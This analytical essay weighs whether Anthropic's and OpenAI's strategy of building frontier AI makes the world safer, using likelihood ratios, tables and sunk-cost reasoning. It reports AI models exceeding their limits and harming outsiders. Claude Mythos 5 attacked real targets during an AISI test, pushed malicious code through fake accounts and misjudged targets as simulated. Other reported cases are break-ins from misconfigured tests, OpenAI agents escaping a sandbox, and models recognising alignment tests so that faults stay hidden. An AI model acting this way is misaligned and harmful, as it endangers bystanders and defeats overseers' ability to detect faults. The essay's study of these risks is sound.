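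Anthropic could point to one sacrifice it had made. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. *Core views* cited this as an example of caution about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and said the company had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between it and the best public systems was smaller. Amodei has since given a more specific reason. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time, reported that Amodei had wanted to avoid triggering a race, and NDTV reported a similar account in February 2026. Both accounts fit what the company wrote in 2023, but they come from people who knew that ChatGPT had started a race.

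Holding Claude back is good evidence that Anthropic cared about acceleration, since Perrigo estimates that it probably cost the company billions of dollars, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic could keep its own acceleration small. In an online discussion of Anthropic's post, one commenter, who was only about 30% confident, suspected that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The mechanism is plausible, because news that something works can be enough to prompt a competitor to build it. Another commenter reported that an Anthropic employee had described the aim as staying near the front of the pack but not at the front. That would be a useful commitment to check, but the report is second-hand, and *Core views* does not include the commitment.

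Anthropic wrote surprisingly little about how it would change other labs. It said that it hoped to spread safe ways of training powerful systems, and that other developers might invest more in safety if they saw that it made models more valuable. Given these statements, Matuschak was slightly too strong in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the post, when he complained that it did not discuss whether other labs would pay attention to its safety work, or the incentives pushing the company to accelerate. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, wrote more explicitly about a "race to the top" that December, in a statement to a US Senate forum. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) said that if frontier labs adopted policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a standard, "we hope this might create" such a race.

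### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and what it would do in each, but did not claim to know which was correct.

In the optimistic scenario, existing safety techniques are largely sufficient. Anthropic's safety work would then matter less, mostly helping useful AI arrive sooner and reducing misuse and other harms. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would then identify the risks and spread safe training methods. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic would then gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster and warn others. If the situation were slightly less bad, the response might be to halt AI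 progress while researchers worked on safety.

This is an unusual thing for a company to publish, because it describes a world in which the company's main product should not exist. It also gives outsiders something to hold the company to. But Anthropic did not say how likely it thought each scenario was. When a reader asked, co-founder Chris Olah replied that staff views averaged out to roughly "a uniform prior over possibilities", meaning that all the possibilities were about equally likely. He said there was no real empirical evidence on the question yet. Olah added that a 33% chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying, and that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario.

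One critic in the same discussion thought the scenarios made the strategy too easy to defend. The company can answer the objection that building bigger models is reckless in a pessimistic world by saying the world may be optimistic, and the objection that its research is unnecessary in an optimistic world by saying the world may be pessimistic. The critic noted that even in the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic concluded that it should build large models so that it could sound the alarm. The strategy may still be right, because under real uncertainty the best choice can be one that does reasonably well in several possible worlds. But if the argument supports the same action in every scenario, the company has no reason to change course when it learns which one it is in, unless it says in advance what would make it stop.

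*Core views* says the company will change direction if it sees evidence that other work is more promising, but this refers to lines of research, such as interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. A lab can be flexible about its research methods and still never reconsider whether to build frontier models.

### Five claims that evidence could count against

The documents contain five premises that an observer can check separately. The fourth column lists observations that a critic and a defender could agree on before knowing the answer.

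| Premise | What OpenAI said | What Anthropic said | What would weaken it | Did the lab name such an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is coming anyway | Almost certainly nobody can stop it | More computing power predictably makes AI more capable, and progress will probably continue | Progress stalls although spending keeps rising, or governments prove able to halt frontier training | OpenAI: no. Anthropic: partly, since it listed technical obstacles that might have stalled progress |
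| Safety research needs frontier models | Not claimed in 2015; the 2018 claim was about influence | Four reasons, plus the need to develop models in-house | Researchers using older or smaller models produce most of the safety methods that frontier labs rely on | OpenAI: no. Anthropic: no, though it granted that smaller models might have been enough |
| A careful lab changes what others do | A leading institution can put everyone's good first, and OpenAI would drive the adoption of safety research | It would spread safe training methods; Kaplan hoped for a race to the top | Rivals copy the lab's products but not its costly precautions, or would have taken the same precautions without it | OpenAI: no. Anthropic: partly, since Kaplan made the hope depend on adoption by other labs |
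| The lab's own acceleration stays small | Not claimed; OpenAI meant to be first, and later feared a race | It must make every effort not to speed up dangerous deployment | Rivals bring forward releases or raise spending because of the lab's models | OpenAI: no. Anthropic: no, though it considered the gap to public systems before releasing Claude |
| The lab will notice if the problem proves unsolvable | Not discussed | Failing safety techniques would be a key indicator | The lab's tests miss dangerous behaviour that other researchers have deliberately hidden in a model | OpenAI: no. Anthropic: partly, since it warned that the worst cases might look like the best ones |

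Anthropic looks better than OpenAI in this comparison, partly because *Core views* is a long essay about strategy, whereas OpenAI's case comes from a few emails, an announcement and a one-page charter. OpenAI may have had better arguments, but a board member cannot test arguments that nobody wrote down.

The labs were most specific about technical progress. Anthropic recalled that in 2019 several problems had seemed like possible "walls" that would slow or halt AI: handling images as well as text, logical reasoning, learning speed, applying skills to new tasks and long-term memory. AI had overcome some of these by 2023, which made most of Anthropic's staff more confident that progress would continue. Their view was testable, and they revised it in line with the evidence. Anthropic also estimated that the computation used to train the largest models might grow about a thousandfold over the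 next five years, which anyone can check in 2028.

The first premise also includes the word "anyway", which is harder to support than "AI will keep improving". In the same essay, Anthropic said that several of its founders had worked out the scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with size and data, and had led the effort to train GPT-3, an early large language model. That work is evidence that they understood where AI was heading, but it can't show that AI would have got there as quickly without them.

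A lab can lose one of these premises and still have a good reason to continue, but each loss makes the remaining ones more important. If smaller models turned out to be good enough for most safety research, OpenAI could still argue that it needs to be at the frontier to have influence, but Anthropic would lose much of its original case and would have to rely more on changing what competitors do. If competitors also ignored its example, even a small amount of acceleration would be hard to justify.

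### Premises that nobody can test in time

Evidence about other labs can arrive early enough to act on. An observer can record when one company introduces a costly precaution, which competitors follow, and what reasons they give. Researchers can also compare safety methods developed on frontier models with those developed on smaller ones.

Waiting will not settle the claims about acceleration and what would have happened anyway, because nobody can observe the world without the lab. Rivals' internal messages might explain the timing of their product releases, but such messages usually become public years later, as Altman's 2015 email did, if at all.

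Testing Anthropic's claim that some dangers appear only near human level requires building systems that might be dangerous. If the dangers appear, the lab was right about the need for frontier models, but it has also built a dangerous one. If they don't appear, either the systems are safe or the lab has failed to detect the dangers.

The same difficulty affects the premise that the lab would notice if safety proved unsolvable. Anthropic named the failure of its safety techniques as "a key indicator". This indicator would work if the techniques failed visibly while models were still weak. But Anthropic had also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones. In those scenarios, the techniques would appear to succeed, and the lab would have no warning until it was too late.

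Good test results would then reveal little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lab considers the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios equally likely. Its model has a 90% chance of passing every safety test in the optimistic scenario and a 60% chance in the intermediate one, where some problems still show. In the pessimistic scenario the chance is also 90%, because the model hides its faults. If the model passes every test, the probability of the pessimistic scenario rises from about 33% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.9), or 37.5%.

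If the lab adds a tool that catches hidden faults four times out of five and never raises a false alarm, a clean result in the pessimistic scenario becomes much less likely (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). The chance of that scenario after a clean result falls to 0.18 / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.18), or about 11%. Repeating a test doesn't help if its result would be the same in the pessimistic scenario. Anthropic understood this, and wrote that telling the best case from the worst seemed nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability, which it called a big, risky bet. The premise that the lab would notice in time therefore depends heavily on one research programme that the company thought might fail.

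Anthropic said it should always act as though it might still be in a pessimistic scenario, or close to one, unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. The essay does not say what this requires in practice. If a pessimistic world is one where nobody should develop very advanced AI, the rule could mean not developing it until Anthropic had that evidence. It could also mean only that the company should keep looking for warning signs while building. Anthropic did not define "sufficient evidence" or say how capable a "very advanced" system would be, so two people could accept the rule and disagree about whether the company was following it.

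In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo that if alignment proved nearly impossible, Anthropic should gather "very strong evidence" before telling officials that there was a clear and present danger. Amodei thought such a warning would not be credible at the time. A high standard of evidence makes sense, because people may ignore a company's real warning if it has raised false alarms before. But in the worst scenario, strong evidence may appear only once very powerful systems exist, so a company that waits for it could keep building until a warning no longer helps.

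## Weighing the evidence for and against the strategy

A good strategy here means one that makes the world safer than it would be without the lab. A lab with a good strategy and a lab with a bad one would both publish safety research, hire safety staff and announce new precautions. Such news is about as likely in either case, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move someone, and is the probability of seeing the evidence if the strategy is good divided by the probability of seeing it if the strategy is bad.

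Suppose a rival adopts one of the lab's costly precautions. If the chance of that was 60% under a good strategy and 20% under a bad one, the likelihood ratio is 3, and someone who thought the strategy equally likely to be good or bad should now put the odds at 3 to 1 that it is good. But if governments were about to require the precaution anyway, the chance might be 90% in both cases. The ratio would then be 1, and the odds should not change. The weight of every item in the record therefore depends on what would have happened without the lab. Bowen's objection that the evidence in the escalation experiments was equivocal amounts to saying that its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

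Nobody can calculate these ratios exactly for a real lab, but an observer can often tell a ratio near 1 from a ratio of 3, which is enough to identify the items of evidence that matter.

### Safety research that needed frontier models

Anthropic argued in 2023 that some serious problems might show up only in very capable models, and in 2026 some did. During a July test of hacking skills at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the test in simulation to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Researchers could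 not have learned this from a model too weak to plan such an attack.

In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a study of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Anthropic had said that researchers would need large models to see how safety properties change as models grow, and this is a good example of such a change.

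Both results support the claim that safety research needs frontier models. They give much weaker support to the claim that a safety-minded lab has to build those models, because neither AISI nor METR builds any. Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar problems in other companies' models, so AISI could probably have done much of this work even if Anthropic had never existed. But outsiders depend on the labs for early access. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had for the first time released its next version without giving it to AISI.

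Some research is only possible for a developer, and the clearest case is Anthropic's search of its own transcripts, which an outsider would not have had. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then filtered roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged, and found no other case as serious.

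Without Anthropic, however, those four break-ins would not have happened. The search counts in favour of the strategy only if it also helps protect people from other labs' models. It may, because other labs have the same problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

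This research is therefore weak evidence for the strategy. It would be stronger evidence if rivals had adopted a safety method that only a safety-minded frontier lab was likely to develop.

### The spread of safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out how it will test its models for catastrophic risks and what safeguards it will apply. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This influence on other companies and on legislation is the best evidence for Anthropic's strategy. The laws matter more than the voluntary frameworks because a law also binds companies that would never have followed Anthropic by choice.

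However, the idea came from outside the labs. METR, a non-profit, introduced it in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Governments then took it up. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and METR reports that four more have joined them. Without Anthropic, METR would still have promoted the idea and governments would probably still have asked for such policies, but they would have lacked a working example from a company that was training frontier models at the time. Companies and legislators find it easier to adapt a document than to write one, so Anthropic may well have made the frameworks arrive sooner or made them more demanding, though it seems unlikely that there would have been none without it.

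The voluntary spread of safety frameworks also has limits. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, at one point named six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not yet published a framework. METR counted twelve frameworks in 2025, and Williams and Freund also counted twelve in 2026, which suggests that adoption had levelled off.

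Publishing a framework also takes fairly little sacrifice, whereas the strategy needs rivals to copy precautions that take more. One test came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let its models be used in autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. The same day, OpenAI agreed to supply its own models for classified work. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics think its contract still permits a wide range of military uses. Anthropic did see some benefit, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, but OpenAI did not copy the refusal when it had the chance.

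A more encouraging case began on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal record of how its models had improved. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on Anthropic and others to follow. Twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and said he was "responding in kind". Both the order of events and the stated reason are public, which is rare. Anthropic would probably not have published the curve that week if OpenAI had stayed silent, so labs can evidently induce each other to make disclosures that involve a real sacrifice. Delaying a model is still a much larger sacrifice than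 disclosing data.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that this kind of influence is strong and that people underestimate it. He describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, and recruiters at rival companies could confirm or deny it. For now the evidence is Amodei's own account. He has a large stake in the answer and does not say which practices spread this way.

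Influence can also make other labs less careful. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That would be further evidence of Anthropic's influence on the industry, but it would count against the strategy. Anyone who credits Anthropic with the 11 frameworks should also hold it partly responsible if the companies that wrote them weaken them.

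### The evidence of acceleration

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had mostly kept from the public. ChatGPT therefore changed when Google released such a product, but probably not whether it could build one. An earlier release still speeds up AI development, because it attracts customers and investors who pay for the next model and engineers who build it. Such a quick reaction is much more likely if OpenAI had a large effect on its rivals than if it had a small one, so it is one of the strongest pieces of evidence against OpenAI's strategy. OpenAI's defenders can reply that legislators and the public also got an earlier warning of what was coming.

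The effect of later Claude releases is harder to trace, since companies seldom explain the timing of their own launches. Some indirect evidence comes from a 2026 petition in which, according to Axios, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies acknowledged that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Every strong Claude model adds to that pressure on other labs, and their models add to the pressure on Anthropic.

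Anthropic also seems to believe that knowledge of its work would speed up its rivals. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave outside evaluators unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Concern about acceleration would explain the redactions, but so would a desire to protect commercial secrets. The redactions also make it harder for outsiders to check how much Anthropic is accelerating the field.

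Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for a leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". This concession is good evidence that acceleration happens, because he has no obvious reason to exaggerate it, but weak evidence that the strategy is bad, since an honest leader with a good strategy would say the same and Anthropic acknowledged the tension as early as 2023. The disagreement is about how large the acceleration is, and Amodei gives no estimate. He says that the company's record "validates the overall strategy", but does not say what record would have failed to validate it. In a footnote, he grants that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could accept a little less influence to cause less acceleration, and a critic could fairly ask why it doesn't.

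### How far OpenAI moved the frontier

The introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, allows a rough estimate of one lab's effect on the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four measures of AI ability sped up at around the time these models appeared. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change. In a 2026 entry in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) broke down an index of AI capabilities by company. The industry's roughly twofold speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up only in late 2025, then caught up and took the lead.

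Suppose that without OpenAI another lab would have made the same advance one year later, roughly when Anthropic did. During that year the frontier moved twice as fast as before, so it ended the year ahead by a year's progress at the old pace. That much progress takes six months at the new pace, so later systems arrive about six months sooner. The true figure could be smaller if Google or another company would have got there before Anthropic, or larger because Anthropic could learn from OpenAI's example and might have taken longer without it. Losing six months does substantial harm if researchers badly need the time, though a strategy with large enough benefits could still justify the loss.

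METR's November 2026 finding about OpenAI is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then roughly seven times as fast after February 2026, by about 0.156 a year. At those rates, it fell more in nine months (about 0.12) than in the previous three years (about 0.07).

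One fairly ordinary explanation, which gw (2026) argued for in an online discussion, *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If so, OpenAI was partly catching up, and the frontier as a whole may have moved much less than OpenAI's curve. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the bend could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

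Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Two broader capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs.

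Even if the sevenfold figure is right, it does not show that OpenAI's strategy is failing. A defender who thinks powerful AI is coming anyway expects rapid progress, and so does a critic who thinks the labs are driving it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 until someone shows that rivals sped up in response, or that nobody else would soon have made the same gains. But if models are improving this quickly, researchers have less time to solve safety problems before the next generation arrives, and any further acceleration does more damage.

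It is also unclear why Anthropic's progress sped up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's view that AI itself probably drove much of the speed-up, though METR had no decisive evidence. The thread by nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale training for reasoning. The difference matters for the strategy because a lab that is catching up adds little to the frontier until it takes the lead, whereas a lab whose models speed up its own research could add more with each generation.

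### How the labs' own models behave

If careful labs build safer models, their models should behave better than those of other companies. The AISI test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 is some evidence against this. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

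AISI also ran the challenge on other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports 122 runs, 10 of which included unsanctioned actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. By these counts, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, and all the other models combined did so in one of 79 runs. The test conditions were unusual, because AISI had left internet access on and Mythos 5 ran without its normal cyber safeguards. A more capable model may also find more ways to misbehave. But the other models faced the same challenge, so the conditions alone cannot explain why Anthropic's model did so much worse.

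Newer Claude models did better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models did better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. This matters a great deal for the strategy, because improved training would show that the lab can find and fix a fault. If the models had only recognised the test, the good results would hide the fault, as in the pessimistic scenario Anthropic described in 2023. METR found that recent models are increasingly able to recognise alignment tests, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

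The incidents also bear on whether a lab would notice a serious problem in time. AISI discovered the Mythos 5 attacks after its security team saw data leaving a test system. One of the four break-ins Anthropic found in its own records dated from January 2026, but the company did not identify it until August. With that record, a lab can hardly claim to detect problems reliably. But Anthropic published what it found and then searched far more widely, and a less careful company might have done neither. Without Anthropic, another lab would probably have built a model with similar faults somewhat later, and might have said less about them.

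Comparing many models on many tasks would be fairer to the labs than judging them by a single incident. In an invented example, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat on 2% of their tasks and other companies' agents cheat on 10%. If the two labs disappeared and their customers moved to the other models, those customers would probably see more cheating.

Even a result that clear would support the strategy only modestly. Customers dislike agents that cheat, so every company has a commercial reason to reduce cheating. If some models recognised the tasks as tests, their low cheating rates might not carry over to ordinary work. A lab that builds the best-behaved model on the market can still push other labs to move faster.

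### How small discounts add up

Almost every item in this record has an innocent explanation, and many of those explanations are reasonable. This can mislead a leader who considers the items one at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader starts out 80% confident that the strategy is good, which is odds of 4 to 1. The leader then meets five independent findings, each twice as likely if the strategy is bad as if it is good. Each finding should halve the odds, so after all five they should be 1 to 8, or about 11% confidence.

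Suppose one of the findings is that a rival brought forward a launch after the lab's own release. The leader first thinks this was 80% likely under a bad strategy and 40% likely under a good one, which gives the ratio of 0.5. A colleague suggests that the rival had planned the earlier date all along. If that is true, the launch was nearly as likely under a good strategy, say 72%, and the ratio is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. If the leader accepts this explanation, and similar ones that raise the ratio to 0.9 for the other four findings, the odds end at 4 × 0.9⁵, or about 2.4 to 1. The leader is still 70% confident after evidence that should have reversed the original view.

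Every step here could be honest, because each explanation could well be right. The error is to treat a plausible explanation as true every time. If each of the five explanations independently had an even chance of being right, all five would be right only once in 32 cases. A leader who allowed for this would put the chance of each finding under a good strategy at 56%, halfway between 40% and 72%. The ratio would then be 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.7. The table shows the odds that the strategy is good, as a number to 1, under each way of counting.

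| Findings so far | Full weight (0.5 each) | Explanation as likely as not (0.7 each) | Explanation accepted (0.9 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 2.36 |

A leader can also have a sound reason to change their confidence very little. If all five findings are the same finding, such as five benchmark scores that rose because of one new model, they should count only once. The odds then fall to 2 to 1, close to where the leader who explained away every finding ended up. An outsider therefore can't tell from a leader's final confidence whether the leader made that error.

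How the leader treats good news is more revealing. Suppose the same leader also sees five favourable findings, each twice as likely if the strategy is good. If the leader weighs all ten findings fairly, they cancel out and the odds stay at 4 to 1. But if the leader gives the good news full weight and explains the bad news away, the odds rise to 4 × 2⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 76 to 1, and a mixed record has made the leader nearly certain. A critic who starts at 1 to 4 and makes the opposite mistake will reach about 1 to 76 from the same findings.

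The best protection is to write down, before seeing a result, how likely it would be under each view, and to test an innocent explanation before accepting it. After the AISI incident, for example, a defender could have said that Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its targets were not real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation and found that the model often attacked even where it said, when asked, that real people would come to harm. The explanation therefore can't excuse all of the model's behaviour, and the incident should keep much of its weight as evidence. Critics who cite the sevenfold fall in OpenAI's loss should be just as willing to test the explanation that OpenAI was catching up. If labs whose pretraining never stalled show the same bend in early 2026, catching up cannot fully explain it.

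## Calculating whether to continue, leaving past spending aside

Even if all of this evidence showed that the world would be safer had Anthropic never existed, it wouldn't follow that Anthropic should close. The founders can't undo the choice they made in 2021, and the world has changed since then, partly because of what they did. The decision should depend on whether continuing, stopping or changing how the lab takes part would pose the least risk to the world from today onwards.

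*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an online review of the research, quotes advice to pretend every so often that you have just been teleported into your present situation. Someone teleported into the job of chief executive at Anthropic would have no earlier decision to defend, but would still have the company's staff, models and contracts, and would still face its rivals.

### Putting numbers on the choice

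The change in risk from continuing is the risk the lab will add by speeding up AI development, minus the risk it will remove through its influence and safety research, minus the risk it will prevent by holding a place that a less careful developer would otherwise take. Each term is in percentage points of the chance of a catastrophe. A positive total means that continuing is more dangerous than leaving the frontier. The numbers in the table are invented.

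| Decision | Acceleration added | Safety gained | Benefit of holding the place | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter, compared with never entering | 3 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Later: continue, compared with leaving | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Later: continue at a slower pace, compared with leaving | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.3 |

At entry, the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so founding this lab raises the risk by one point and is a mistake. Some years later, rivals have copied its methods and investors have put money into its competitors. Two of the three points of acceleration will now remain whatever the lab does, so they no longer count against continuing. The sum is now 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so continuing lowers the risk by one point.

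A founder of this lab who says "we were wrong to start and we are right to stay" commits no fallacy. The two points of risk that founding the lab added are a sunk cost, which the founder should ignore when deciding whether to stay. But the founder still has to accept that starting was wrong, because risk is higher than if the lab had never existed, by one point if it stays and by two if it leaves.

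*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a business example with the same structure from Arkes and Blumer. In the 1880s Thomas Edison's lamp factory was running below capacity. Edison raised output by 25%, which added only 2% to costs, and sold the extra lamps in Europe for less than the full cost of making a lamp. His associates thought this was a poor idea, but he had to pay for the factory either way, so the extra lamps made money.

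Nobody could estimate these terms for a real lab to within a point, but rough numbers still help show what the decision depends on. In the example, the remaining acceleration and the safety gained cancel out, so the case for staying depends entirely on the claim about a less careful developer. If the remaining acceleration were 2.5 points instead of 1, staying would raise the risk by half a point even if that claim were true.

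### The option between staying and leaving

The slower lab in the table trains its models later and lets others lead. It gives up a fifth of both its influence and the benefit of holding its place, but it removes most of the acceleration it causes, because rivals react less to a lab that isn't overtaking them. Its total of −1.3 is better than the totals for leaving and for staying at full speed.

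People who argue only about whether a lab should stay or leave will miss the option of staying at a slower pace. Defenders show that staying is better than leaving and take this as approval of the current pace, while critics show that the current pace is reckless and conclude that the lab should close. Both sides can be right about what they show, even though their conclusions don't follow from it.

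But going slower would be worse than full speed if it halved the two benefits, since the total would then be 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.7. Which is better depends on how quickly a lab loses influence as it falls behind. Anthropic's history suggests that this happens fairly slowly. It published its safety framework in 2023, about two years before its models took the lead, and other companies and legislators still drew on it.

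The decision also depends on how rivals would respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical labs racing through the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. Each lab puts half of its computing power into more capable models (its research share). The period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The table shows the results if one lab cuts its research share and if a rule makes all three cut theirs to the same level.

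| Research share after the cut | Rivals' share if one lab cuts | Chance of catastrophe if one lab cuts | Chance of catastrophe if all cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In this model, one lab's restraint is useful, but it achieves only 27% to 30% of what a common rule would. The rivals' reaction depends on the size of the prize for winning. If that prize were smaller compared with what every surviving lab receives, a small cut by one lab would make the others speed up.

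Gan presents the numbers as illustrations, and they cover only part of the calculation. The labs in the model are equally careful and can't influence each other's safety work, so the model leaves out benefits that a real lab might lose by holding back. A defender of full speed can accept Gan's results and still think those benefits outweigh the reduction in risk.

### One step or the whole path

Considering only future costs and benefits can also mislead. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed. The executive expected that by the time they challenged the licence, so much would be built that nobody sensible would halt the work. Arkes and Blumer call this thinking irrational, but the plan might have worked on rational officials too, since finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one.

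A lab can get into the same position without planning to. Suppose it must build five more models to hold its place until the danger has passed. Each model adds 0.6 points of risk through acceleration, and the influence the lab has from holding its place to the end lowers the risk by 1 point. Before each model, the leaders compare that model's harm with the full benefit of holding the place, calculate a net change in risk of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 points, and continue.

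| Models still to build | Change in risk, counting the next model's harm | Change in risk, counting the harm of all remaining models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.4 | +2.0 |
| 4 | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| 3 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| 2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

By the end, the lab has added 3 points of risk for a benefit of 1 point, because its leaders counted the same benefit five times. If they had counted all the harm required to keep the lab's place, they would have left at the start. Continuing is correct only before the last model, when the harm from the first four has already been done. The one point of remaining acceleration in the earlier example therefore has to include the acceleration from every model the lab expects to build.

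Judging the whole policy makes sense when a decision will recur or when its benefit depends on later steps. The decision to build a new frontier model nearly always meets both conditions. It is right to judge a single step on its own when it commits the lab to nothing further, such as letting outside researchers study a model the lab has already trained.

Regulators also have reason to consider the policy they set, because other developers will learn from how they treat this lab. If regulators let every lab continue once its harm is irreversible, future founders have a reason to make their harm irreversible quickly. Regulators could instead let a lab continue if that lowers the risk, and still hold it liable for the harm it caused by entering the field.

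### When past investment should count

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is often rational to consider past investment when deciding what to do next, because it carries information, affects reputations, and leaves people with less money and time.

Years of unsuccessful work are evidence of how much more work a project needs. In an earlier version of the paper, McAfee and colleagues point out that past investment is uninformative only when the chance of success at each step never changes. In most projects it does change, and the chance that the next step succeeds can rise while the chance that the project ever succeeds falls. Suppose there is a 50% chance that exactly one of ten approaches to controlling very capable AI works, and otherwise none does. If researchers try eight without success, the chance that the next one works rises from 5% to about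 8%, because so few are left, but the chance that any of the ten works falls from 50% to about 17%.

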